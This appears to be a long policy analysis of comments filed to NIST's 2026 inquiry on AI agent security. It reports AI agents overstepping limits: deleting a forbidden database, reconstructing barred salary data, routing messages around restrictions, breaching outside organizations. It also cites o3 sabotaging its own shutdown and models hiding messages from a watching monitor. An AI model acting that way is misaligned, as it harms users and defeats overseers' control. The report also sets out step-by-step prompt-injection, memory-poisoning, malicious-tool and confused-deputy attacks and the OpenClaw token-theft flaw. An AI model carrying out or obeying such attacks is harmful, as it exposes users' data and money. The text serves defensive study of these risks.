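Published figures for the number of comments differ widely. Cybersecurity Dive reported, based on the docket, that more than 930 organizations and individuals had commented by the deadline. In Wallsten and Oh Lam's June roundup, the highest docket number is 0535, and they wrote that commenters had filed "over 80 substantive comments".

The first two figures differ because the counter on regulations.gov includes every submission, while the agency reviews submissions before posting them and can hold some back, typically duplicates, form letters and messages that are abusive or off the subject. NIST's promise to post comments covered only relevant ones that met the deadline. Judging by the docket numbers, it had posted somewhat more than 500. Attachments do not inflate this figure, since Palantir's comment and the blog post attached to it share the number 0386.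 The figure is an estimate because the roundup may not include the last comment posted and an agency can leave gaps in the numbering. The remaining 400 or so were most likely duplicates or irrelevant. The figure of 930 counts submissions, not people or organizations, and CrowdStrike, for one, filed twice.

The figure of 80 is a judgment about quality. Wallsten and Oh Lam present their roundups as selections of filings that they find noteworthy, and they did not say what made a comment substantive. Their list omits several serious responses:

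- Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), in *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, wrote for an association of more than 270 computing research organizations in North America. Their response is dated March 11, two days after the deadline, and NIST had warned that it might not consider late submissions.
- The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* comes from a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. It follows NIST's own topics and concentrates on the priority questions.
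- The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes comments from two industry coalitions, written from the perspective of companies that are putting agents to use.

NIST received over 930 submissions and posted somewhat more than 500. At least 80 of the posted submissions were detailed comments from organizations with some expertise.

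### Who they were

Companies submitted about 40 of the 72 filings on the list compiled by Wallsten and Oh Lam. These companies include developers of leading models (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Leidos, and the consultancies BCG and PwC. JPMorgan Chase is one of the few companies on the list that mainly buy this kind of technology. Trade associations for software, telecommunications, banking and other industries submitted about a dozen filings.

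Researchers at Princeton, MIT, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School also commented, as did several think tanks. The only American government body on the list is the California Privacy Protection Agency. The few filings from abroad came mostly from large companies such as Ericsson and Hitachi. The list includes no consumer organization, though consumers will bear some of the losses when an agent mishandles their money or data.

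Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think one company could have steered the outcome. The commenters sell many parts of an agent system, including models, cloud services, monitoring tools and sandboxes, and no single part is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to prevail. Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more that NIST will choose one company's design as the standard, since every competitor would then have to build to it. They found only one filer, the app developers' association ACT, that directly raised the danger of guidance that only very large companies can afford to follow.

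Their argument is convincing about individual companies, but much less so about sellers as a group. Okta, which sells identity management, recommended treating agents as "first-class digital identities", and other companies also recommended the kind of protection they sell. These companies may well be right, since a company that has worked on a problem for years often knows the most about it. But agreement among twenty vendors that agents need more security products is weaker evidence than the same agreement among twenty customers.

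The docket also includes comments from people with no large organization behind them. Piller (2026), founder of the company Experiential AGI, argued in *Response to NIST Request for Information* that ordinary access controls are insufficient for agents that work over long periods and across many services, and proposed treating the relationship between human and machine as the basic unit of security. Hundreds of the posted comments do not appear in the roundup, and many probably came from individuals and small firms. These comments have received much less attention than those from well-known companies, so published accounts of what "commenters" wanted mostly describe the views of large organizations.

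## Comments of March 2026: how agents can be attacked

Wallsten and Oh Lam call indirect prompt injection the consensus top threat in the docket. Commenters also warned about corrupted memory, compromised tools and agents that mislead one another. Most of these are other ways to inject prompts, since the attacker's text still ends up in the model's input, but they differ in how long the harm takes to appear and which checks miss it.

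### A poisoned web page

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, describe a web page that makes a browsing agent read the user's Google Calendar and send the entries to an attacker. They wrote the paper as the official comment of Perplexity, an AI search company whose agents have millions of users. They give the example in a single sentence, but the attack takes several steps. Suppose the user wants a hotel:

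1. The attacker hides instructions in a page that agents are likely to visit, for instance in a hotel review, in type too pale for a person to notice.
2. The user asks the agent to compare hotels, and the agent opens the page. The scaffold adds the page's text, including the hidden part, to the model's input.
3. The model mistakes the instructions for part of its task and writes a tool call to the calendar. The scaffold runs it with the user's login, because she connected her calendar months ago so that the agent could book meetings.
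4. The entries come back as text. The model's input now contains both the private data and the attacker's directions for where to send it.
5. The model calls another tool, perhaps to open an address on the attacker's server with the calendar entries written into the address. The attacker reads them in the server's log.
6. The agent finishes comparing hotels and gives the user a normal answer.

The attacker never touches the user's computer or learns her password. The agent also makes each of these tool calls in ordinary use, so a log of the session would show a page visit, a calendar lookup and another page visit. The harm comes from combining private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data out.

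Web browsers have long defended against something similar with the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading data belonging to another. Under this policy, the hotel page can't read a calendar that is open in the next tab. Li and colleagues point out that browsers leave actions across sites to the human user, assuming she can judge the risk. A browsing agent now takes many of those actions for her, and the policy doesn't stop the agent because it has permission to read both the hotel page and the calendar.

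An attacker may not need to hide an instruction. CCIA, a trade association of technology and communications companies, warned that agents also act on product listings, reviews and other structured data that attackers can manipulate. If an agent is told to buy the best-reviewed kettle, a seller can get its own kettle chosen by posting two hundred fake reviews. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss these reviews, because they contain only false praise. Li and colleagues count this sort of purchase as a loss of integrity. Their example is an agent that buys from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less.

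### Memory that carries the attack forward

In the calendar attack, the theft follows within seconds of the agent reading the page, but if an agent has a memory, the harm can come weeks later. Many agents save notes, such as a user's preferences, summaries of documents and methods that succeeded, and the scaffold puts these notes back into the model's input in later sessions. Anthropic (2026) described in its comment how an attacker can exploit this by planting misleading content in a document or a tool's output for the agent to save.

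In the invoice example, an attacker alters a supplier's brochure to add that the supplier has moved to a new bank, along with an account number. The agent summarizes the brochure and saves the number. A filter scans the brochure and passes it, because companies do change banks. Six weeks later a genuine invoice arrives, and the agent sends the payment to the attacker's account.

A check on incoming text misses the attack because the brochure looks harmless at that point. Checking the payment later doesn't help much either, because the invoice is real and the payment follows logically from a saved note that appears trustworthy. Anthropic adds that an agent can also corrupt its memory without an attacker, by saving a wrong guess or a fact that later goes out of date. An investigator who finds the false account number therefore can't assume that somebody planted it.

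The damage from such an attack lasts as long as the storage does, according to *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If the scaffold wipes the notes after each task, the false account number disappears with them. Otherwise it can stay indefinitely. Some organizations also let agents share a memory, so one bad note can mislead agents that never read the brochure.

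Hayum and colleagues also argue that a compromised agent is harder to recognize than compromised software. An ordinary break-in usually leaves something to inspect, such as an altered program file, but a compromised agent may just produce slightly wrong work. This seems right especially for an agent's memory, where the only trace of an attack may be one plausible sentence among thousands.

### Tools that change after approval

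Agents get much of their usefulness from tools that other companies run. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed and later gave to the Linux Foundation. An MCP server offers an agent one or more tools and describes each in plain language. The model uses these descriptions to choose which tool to call.

The operator of a tool can therefore put text in front of the model before the agent uses the tool. OpenID Foundation (2026), a body that develops standards for online identity, warned that a malicious server can write descriptions that trick an agent into leaking secrets or running harmful code. For example, the description of a weather tool might state that every request must include the contents of a password file. A person reading this would be suspicious, but few users read tool descriptions.

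The operator can also attack an agent through the tool's output. In a supply chain attack, somebody tampers with a component that a software company gets from a supplier. Anthropic points out that a compromised agent tool is worse than an ordinary bad component, because it returns text directly to the model as well as running code. Traditional supply chain guidance covers only the code.

Approval is a weak safeguard for tools on somebody else's server, because the tools can change afterwards. Suppose a company tests a currency converter, finds it harmless and approves it for its agents. A year later, a criminal buys the converter from its owner. The tool still returns the right exchange rate, but now adds a request for the agent's recent files. Nothing has changed on the company's own computers, and its records still list the tool as approved. Anthropic considers this risk greatest for remote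 tools and much smaller for locally installed ones, because users can inspect one version of a local tool and keep using it. However, they then miss later security fixes until they inspect a new version.

Some tools are malicious from the start. FDD's comment, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), reports 824 malicious skills among the roughly 10,700 on the ClawHub marketplace, or about one in thirteen. According to the comment, these skills secretly gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach. The blog post it cites, by the security firm Koi, has the lower figure of 341 in its title, so Koi presumably found more after first publishing. One in thirteen is a share of listings, not downloads, so it doesn't measure how likely a user was to install one.

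### When agents pass text to one another

Suppose the company now splits the invoice work among three agents. A reader opens suppliers' emails and summarizes them, a coordinator decides what to do, and a payer can move money but takes orders only from the coordinator. An attacker sends the reader an email with hidden instructions. The reader then writes in its summary that a manager has approved an urgent payment to a new account. The coordinator orders the payment, and the payer checks that the order came from the coordinator, then pays.

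Computer scientists call the payer a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. In Norm Hardy's classic example from 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission named the company's billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. Li and colleagues expect the same problem with agents when an attacker manipulates an outer agent into instructing a more privileged inner one. The attack would have failed if the reader had handled the whole job alone, because the reader has no permission to pay anybody. The commenters disagree about what permissions one agent should pass to another.

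The example also depends on the coordinator accepting the reader's summary. Developers train models to be wary of instructions in web pages and emails, but a summary from a sub-agent looks more like a colleague's report. Anthropic argues that a parent agent will probably trust such a summary more than raw outside data, which gives the attacker "a promotion in perceived authority". Summarizing can also remove warning signs such as white text, odd formatting and an unknown sender, so that the coordinator sees only a sentence about an approved payment.

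Asking more agents for their opinion may not help. Anthropic lists false consensus among its concerns, because a compromised agent can sway the others it talks to. Software can check the fixed-format messages that ordinary programs exchange, but agents write to each other in natural language, and software can't easily check whether a persuasive paragraph is true. If the coordinator asks three agents to confirm the account number and all three look in the same poisoned memory, they will all confirm the same wrong number.

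In the worst case, the attacker's text copies itself from agent to agent. *Agent Smith*, a paper by Gu and others that Hayum and colleagues cite, describes an experiment in which a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to drop its safety rules) was put into one agent's memory. Agents then talked in random pairs, and after 27 to 31 rounds the jailbreak had reached all one million of them. It spread quickly because each newly infected agent could infect others. If every infected agent passed the jailbreak to one new agent per round, the total would double each time and pass a million after 20 rounds. The actual spread took longer, at least partly because infected agents increasingly met others that already had it. Companies don't pair their agents at random, and Hayum and colleagues concede that real systems are less uniform, but an agent that talks to two others can still infect both.

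Errors can cascade through a group of agents with or without an attacker. Li and colleagues describe a coordinator that divides a task among sub-agents, one of which fails. The agents waiting for its result then stall, produce wrong output or keep retrying, which puts more load on the systems they share. Retries can turn one request into 27 database calls if a coordinator tries a failing step three times, each attempt makes a sub-agent call a tool up to three times, and each tool call contacts a database up to three times. An attacker can also cause such an overload on purpose with few resources, because running a language model takes far more computing power than sending it a message.

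CNAS compares this danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of high-frequency trading programs. The comparison shows how little people can do once automated systems react to each other faster than anyone can follow. It is less useful as a forecast, because the trading programs all acted on the same market within fractions of a second, while most companies' agents are slower and share much less.

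The Future of Life Institute (2026) took the argument furthest, writing that interactions between agents can cause harm even when no agent is compromised, and that monitoring each agent separately, however thoroughly, cannot detect it. NIST could then certify every part of a system that is dangerous as a whole.

CNAS offers some experimental support for this. Piatti and others had language models share a fishing lake, a pasture and a polluting industry, and only two of the 15 models avoided exhausting the resource. Motwani and others showed that models can hide messages to each other in normal-looking text, even when an equally capable model is watching. Both papers date from 2024, so the models they tested are now very old. According to Hayum and colleagues, more capable models did better in both experiments. If that trend has continued, today's agents should be better at both preserving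 shared resources and hiding messages.

Splitting the work among agents can also make a system safer, as Anthropic pointed out in the same comment. If the reader agent had no tools, it could still write a false summary when hijacked, but it could not open the calendar, send mail or pay anyone. The stranger's email would also never enter the coordinator's input.

Whether this works depends on what the reader may send back. If it can return only an invoice number and an amount, software can check both, and the attacker has almost no room to write instructions. If it can return a free-form summary, the attacker's text can still reach the coordinator, and it will look more trustworthy because it comes from the reader. Limiting what agents can send each other therefore matters more than how many agents there are. Anthropic asked NIST not to prescribe a particular arrangement yet, since companies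 are still trying out many. Li and colleagues wanted NIST to publish reference models for trust and delegation between agents.

### The OpenClaw flaw

All these attacks exploit a model that reads text and chooses actions, but one of the most serious agent flaws that commenters cited did not involve the model.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that connects AI models to a user's files and to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Discord. It appeared in November 2025 and grew very quickly. A program called the gateway runs on the user's computer and handles the connections, and the user controls it from a page in her web browser. In late January 2026 researchers at the firm DepthFirst found a flaw in this page, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. It became CVE-2026-25253, its number in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. GitLab's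 *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains how the attack works:

1. The control page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, without checking the address.
2. As soon as the page loaded, it connected to that address and sent the user's stored token, which works like a password.
3. An attacker could therefore make a link that named the attacker's own server. If the user clicked the link, or merely visited a malicious site, the attacker received the token.
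4. With the token, the attacker could connect to the user's real gateway, change the settings for the sandbox and the tools, and run commands on her computer.

Li and colleagues observe that agents like OpenClaw reduce their exposure to the internet by having the gateway accept connections only from the user's own computer. That setting did not stop this attack, because the user's browser runs on the same computer and made the first connection.

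No model read a hidden instruction or made a bad decision, so better training against injection would not have helped. The underlying mistake was to trust an address that arrived in a link, an error web programmers have made and corrected for decades. NIST's notice set aside ordinary software flaws, so on a strict reading this one was outside its scope. Li and colleagues raised it to argue that anyone judging an agent's security must also look at the software people build to make agents possible.

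Riggs and colleagues found that commenters widely agreed that agents present novel threats, but the case shows that some of the worst threats are old. FDD went further and wrote that none of the threats it discussed, including prompt injection, is unique to agents, though it then named the interaction of several agents as a new difficulty. Its argument is weaker than it looks because it uses "backdoor" to mean both hidden behavior in a model and BRICKSTORM, a conventional Chinese hacking operation against widely used business systems. A company that finds a malicious program can remove it, but it can't simply delete a trigger from a model.

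The agent made the old mistake more dangerous. A stolen token for a recipe website exposes the user's recipes, while OpenClaw's token gave an attacker control of a program with access to the user's files and messages.

The strongest argument for novelty is that the two kinds of flaw are fixed differently. OpenClaw's developers released a corrected version, 2026.1.29, before the details became public, and anyone could test that the attack no longer worked. Hayum and colleagues argue that developers cannot repair a model this way. Developers can retrain it, but they cannot easily confirm that the weakness is gone or that the repair also works against attacks worded differently.

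### How the lists compare

Other commenters divided the threats differently. The software trade association BSA named four, according to Cybersecurity Dive: agents act in the real world without enough oversight, switch between tools in ways that fixed policies can't follow, retain information that attackers can poison, and behave too variably for rule-based controls. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit that leading AI developers support, also named four, which it called rogue action, disclosure of sensitive data, integrity attacks and unsafe configuration.

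| Commenter | Main threats | Threats among several agents |
|---|---|---|
| BSA, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive | Actions without oversight; changing tools; poisoned memory; variable behavior | None among the four |
| Frontier Model Forum | Rogue action; data disclosure; tampering during training; unsafe configuration | "New risks", as a research topic |
| CCIA | Indirect prompt injection; manipulated listings and reviews | Agents misread one another |
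| FDD (Siskind and colleagues) | Backdoors; prompt injection; data poisoning | Compromise spreads and is hard to trace |
| CNAS (Hayum and colleagues) | Many untrusted inputs; lasting memory; broad permissions; weak isolation | Conflict, cascades, collusion, spreading jailbreaks, counterparts nobody can verify |

The lists overlap less than they seem to, because they contain different kinds of things. BSA mostly listed properties of agents, such as variable behavior, which is not an attack but makes attacks harder to rule out. The Frontier Model Forum mixed results with causes, so prompt injection appears under both rogue action and data disclosure. CNAS came closest to a method for judging a particular agent. It listed ten features of a deployment, including the inputs, the memory, the permissions and whether actions can be reversed, and argued that two agents with the same model can carry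 completely different risks.

Unsafe configuration deserves more attention than it got. The Frontier Model Forum was the only one of the five to make it a main heading. It described how weak authentication can turn a small prompt manipulation into a wider breach. CAISI had found a similar problem in ChatGPT Agent, where hijacking made two ordinary software flaws dangerous.

### From research to attacks on deployed agents

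Anthropic wrote that the threats it described came from its own research and red-teaming "rather than observed incidents". It thought most criminals still earned more from phishing and ransomware than they would from attacking agents, but expected this to change as companies gave agents access to more valuable things.

That account of hijacking through hidden text was reasonable, but it didn't cover every attack on agents and their users. The malicious skills on ClawHub were already available in February. Li and colleagues described several documented security incidents with OpenClaw, including CVE-2026-25253, though a flaw can receive a CVE number without anyone having exploited it. In the official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the possible impact as total on February 3 but listed exploitation only as a proof of concept, meaning that researchers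 had shown the attack worked but CISA was not recording its use by criminals.

Siskind and colleagues made the bolder claim that deployed agents were already injecting instructions into one another and getting them to delete their own accounts or spread jailbreaks. They cited a news article whose headline, about state hackers using Google's AI, is a poor fit for that claim. The Future of Life Institute cited a more relevant source, a brief by the Network Contagion Research Institute on hostile and coordinated behavior on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. CCIA thought the headlines about such agents exaggerated their abilities and that exposed access keys were the more real concern.

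In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. This is the first step of Perplexity's calendar example, but on real websites and aimed at money. The finding shows that attackers were trying this, but not that any agent paid. In August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents. Such tools let people attack agents without working out the method themselves.

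Researchers also broke products that people use. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent, and one attack worked through poisoned memory. Like CAISI's experiments, these demonstrations are evidence of what attackers could do.

The largest theft so far involving an AI tool took place on October 29, when hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance says that over several months the hackers used fake job interviews, altered a developer tool and compromised internal AI tools (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company has since rebuilt systems and revoked credentials linked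 to the affected engineers.

The AI tool was one part of this attack, and perhaps not the decisive one. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert described Binance's own AI tools as part of the attack, but saw a risk in fake interviews as well as in poor security for AI at work. An attacker who controls an engineer's account has less need for hidden text, because they can give the company's agent instructions directly and it will treat them as the engineer's.

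## Harm from an agent that nobody attacked

An agent can also do damage when no attacker is involved. NIST listed this as the last of its three risks, and Anthropic discussed it in its comment before turning to attacks. It argued that NIST's guidance has no name for such harm and asked NIST to develop terms for it.

### Anthropic's argument

NIST's guides to securing AI deal with harm from outsiders who attack a system and from people who deliberately misuse it. Anthropic described a third source of harm, an agent that does something harmful even though it works properly, stays within its permissions, and nobody has tampered with it.

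Whether this counts as a security incident depends on the definition in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), the law on the security of federal agencies' computers. NIST repeats the definition in SP 800-61, its guide to incident response, and organizations can use it to decide when to call in their response team and whom to notify. According to Anthropic, an event meets the definition only if it happens "without lawful authority" and jeopardizes confidentiality, integrity or availability.

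Anthropic argued that harm from an uncompromised agent may meet neither test. The agent arguably has lawful authority, because the user gave it access. The harm is also often an action in the world, while the three properties describe the state of data. An organization can therefore suffer a loss that its own rules don't treat as an incident.

Anthropic gave three examples (the figures below are only illustrations):

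- A user wants old mail cleared out and tells an agent to delete last month's messages "and all emails from a specific person". The user means emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. If the mailbox holds 400 emails from last month and 900 from that person, with 30 in both groups, the user expects to lose 30 emails and loses 400 + 900 − 30 = 1,270.
- An agent has no access to email but can edit the calendar. It passes on a message by writing it into the description of a one-on-one meeting invitation.
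- A company bars an agent from its personnel system. The agent works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. If a budget shows $520,000 for four salaries and three offer letters add up to $390,000, the fourth person earns $130,000. The agent had permission to read every one of these documents.

Anthropic wrote that in all three cases, the agent pursues the user's stated goal in a way the user never meant to authorize. Developers can't simply remove the ability to find such methods, because it also makes agents useful.

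Anthropic found the same omission across NIST's publications. The guide to attacks on machine learning excludes failures that come from design flaws. A footnote in the draft on misuse excludes accidents, and the guide to secure development stops before deployment. A draft of the *Generative AI Profile* listed badly specified goals and deceptive behavior by AI systems as a risk, but NIST removed this from the final version. SP 800-61 gives seven examples of incidents, all caused by attackers.

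A later presentation by the guide's first author, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), supports Anthropic on this point. It lists the roles AI can play in an incident: the victim, a tool for deceiving people, or a "force-multiplier" for the attacker or the defender. The list does not include an agent that causes the incident by itself.

### Testing the definition

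Anthropic quoted only the first half of the definition of an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of SP 800-61, gives the full definition. The second half covers any actual or imminent breach of the law or of an organization's rules on security and acceptable use. The word "or" joins the two halves, so a breach of policy is an incident even if the agent had lawful authority and no data was harmed.

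A company could therefore already record two of Anthropic's three examples as incidents if its policy states that agents may not contact people, or that only the personnel department may know salaries. But few companies will have thought to forbid messages in calendar invitations, and a policy written for employees may not apply to software. The deletion probably violates no policy, since people may delete their own mail. The gap is smaller than Anthropic claimed, but it still includes the cases Anthropic worried about most, in which the agent finds a method that nobody thought to forbid.

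Definitions other than FISMA's are also in use. NIST's online glossary includes an older one, from a federal standard, that leaves out the words "without lawful authority". NIST still uses it in several guides, including its guide to securing industrial equipment. Control Global's *Issues with Identifying Control System Cyber Incidents* points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts policy violations "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". Anthropic chose the definition that matters most to incident responders, but an organization that wanted to count the lost emails as an incident could find official wording that allows it.

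Anthropic's word "arguably" seems about right, because it is uncertain whether an agent has lawful authority for everything its permissions allow. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money, in a database he was entitled to use for work, had not exceeded his authorized access under the federal computer crime law, despite his improper purpose. FISMA is a different law, but similar reasoning would favor Anthropic, because the agent used a calendar it had permission to use. The law on people who act for others suggests a different answer. An employee's authority extends to what the employee reasonably believes the employer wants, and someone barred from the personnel system could hardly believe that the company wanted its salaries reconstructed.

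Its claim that the harm falls outside confidentiality, integrity and availability is weaker. The deletion is a loss of availability, because the user can no longer read the emails. It is probably also a loss of integrity, because FISMA describes integrity as guarding against the "improper" modification or destruction of information. In Perplexity's comment, Li and colleagues define integrity more broadly, so that a system loses it when its data or actions change in "unauthorized, unintended, or misleading ways". Their examples include deleted files and unintended emails, so the calendar message would probably count too. They also write that such failures can happen without an adversary, for instance through model errors. But almost every software bug changes something in an unintended way, so a security team that adopted this definition would be responsible for nearly all bugs.

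Anthropic sees no technical breach of confidentiality in the salary example because the agent read only permitted documents, but security researchers would dispute this. Since the 1970s they have studied how people can deduce secrets from permitted database queries, which they call the inference problem. The US government can likewise classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something secret. Few companies, however, check what a reader could deduce from all the files they share.

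### Security or reliability

A company might still leave such failures to the engineers who fix bugs rather than to its security team, and this seems right for the deletion. A literal reading of the request even supports what the agent did. The remedies are also ordinary. The agent could ask before deleting 1,270 emails, and the mail program could keep deleted messages for a month.

Security work differs from accident prevention mainly because attackers look for weaknesses. Suppose an agent misreads one deletion request in 10,000 and a company makes 100 such requests a day. Without an attacker, the error will occur about once every 100 days. An attacker who knows which wording triggers the error can cause it whenever they like.

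The calendar message is harder to classify because the agent, like an attacker, used another route when it found one closed. Some restrictions work only because people rarely bother to look for a way around them. They won't stop an agent that can quickly try many routes, so a company has to design its limits as if for an attacker.

Security engineers have long dealt with accidents as well as attacks. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor quoted in Control Global, wrote that they build systems to remain dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". The same article mentions the worldwide outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike had permission to install the update, and nobody had attacked the company. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, divides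 AI incidents into intentional harms, including backdoors and data poisoning, and unintentional ones, including "unauthorized decisions" and user error.

These precedents weaken Anthropic's claim that harm of this kind "barely existed" in traditional software. The newer difficulty is that an agent chooses the harmful step while it works, so engineers can't find it in the code beforehand. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people classify these failures. It wrote that they are neither conventional bugs nor user errors, but a customer whose mailbox was emptied by an agent could reasonably call the agent defective.

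The Future of Life Institute warned that even an uncompromised agent can be a "synthetic insider threat", using legitimate access to pursue misaligned goals. Ordinary defenses look for people without permission, but this agent has permission. It might slowly collect data and passwords through steps that are each allowed, and it has no colleagues who might notice a change in its behavior. The institute wanted organizations to treat this accumulation as a warning sign, even if no single step sets off an alarm.

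This agent is more dangerous than Anthropic's, which was trying to do what its user asked. As evidence that the threat is real, the institute cited tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. In those runs, the researchers had not told the model to allow the shutdown. When they did, the number fell to seven. Both results are worrying, but the difference suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the behavior, which makes it closer to Anthropic's examples than to a scheming insider.

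The institute's comparison with insiders also fits an existing category that Anthropic overlooked. In SP 800-53, NIST defines an insider threat as the danger that someone will use authorized access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes well-meaning employees who make mistakes. NIST wrote the definition for people but would need to change it only slightly to cover agents.

According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Microsoft, Amazon, Hitachi and many other commenters wanted NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than build a separate one. This is compatible with Anthropic's request, because NIST could add a new term to SP 800-61. But if NIST only added controls for agents to SP 800-53, the problem would remain, because that catalog uses the same FISMA definition of an incident.

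### Real cases

Agents had caused harm of this kind before NIST published its request. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database for an app he was building, although he had told it to change nothing. He later recovered the data.

Much more serious cases came to light in the summer of 2026. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within about a month that their prototype agents had breached real organizations during tests, without human prompting. One victim, the AI model host Hugging Face, afterwards briefed 650 corporate security chiefs.

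Matias and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that OpenAI had run its test with insufficient safeguards. Other developers then found similar, previously unknown incidents at their own firms. Some found theirs only after OpenAI's case gave them a reason to look, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

In October 2026 Anthropic also reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The breaches disclosed in the summer differ from Anthropic's March examples because the owners of the breached systems had given the agents no permission at all. For Hugging Face, the breach was plainly a cybersecurity incident under FISMA's definition. The developers, however, had no established term for an agent breaking into somebody else's systems when nobody had attacked the agent.

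### The "control incident"

NIST had started work on such a term before the summer. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at a workshop on May 14, 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed separating attacks on AI from "AI-induced incidents", in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Their examples of malfunction included specification gaming. They planned to focus on harm to national security and public safety, so a lost mailbox probably would not have qualified.

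In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gave a more precise definition. In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

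The agencies quoted the FISMA definition in full and explained how the two terms differ. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent can cause a control incident without breaching any computer, for instance by making a payment or moving a machine without authorization.

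The new definition depends on whether the agent crossed its operator's limits. It does not use lawful authority or the state of data, the tests that troubled Anthropic. The table applies the two definitions to the cases above.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident (FISMA) | Control incident (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Too many emails deleted | Doubtful: emails are lost, but the user asked for a deletion | Probably not: the agent crossed no limit |
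| Message in a calendar invitation | Yes, if a policy forbids it | Yes, if significant |
| Salaries deduced from permitted files | Yes, if a policy restricts salary data; otherwise disputed | Yes, if significant and the operator had not asked for them |
| Replit's deleted database | Probably: the owner had forbidden changes | Yes |
| Test agents that breached other organizations | Yes, for the victims | Yes, for the developers |

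The definition therefore fills most of the gap for agents that get around a limit, but not for agents that misunderstand a request. This narrower scope may be right, because a definition that covered every misunderstanding would count ordinary errors as incidents. The word "significant" leaves a lot of room for judgment, though, and the agencies left severity scores for future work.

The exclusion of attacks will be hard to apply in practice. When an agent starts behaving strangely, its operator usually doesn't know whether hidden text on a web page caused it. Ruling out an attack may take days of reading logs, and a backdoor could still go unnoticed. The operator may have to respond before knowing whether the event was an attack.

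The guidance consists of ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff and the organization ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** collect and analyze evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume.
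- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

Many of the detailed steps are standard security advice, such as giving agents only the access they need. Others reflect the summer's events more directly. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in a system's configuration, as security engineers expect attackers to do. They also recommend giving agents written instructions that clearly state the limits of the task, both to guide the agent and to make it easier to establish later that it crossed a limit.

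The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that the practices matter especially for models that are not yet on the market or that run with reduced safeguards. The practices "may also apply" to companies that use such agents, but an accounting firm with an invoice agent is not the intended reader. The new term therefore comes from a document that few of the people in Anthropic's March examples would consult, since those examples all concerned agents in everyday use.

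Matias and Zhang are concerned about the attention to leading developers and argue that open models and widely available agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. They write that by early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents, many for finance and business.

### What the victims get

Press coverage, such as *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), described the agents as "rogue". The word suggests hostility, which the official definition of a control incident doesn't require. An agent that oversteps its limits to satisfy its user can also cause one.

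In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objected on December 3 that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells help with detecting and responding to attacks on cloud systems, and would benefit if more potential victims bought such help.

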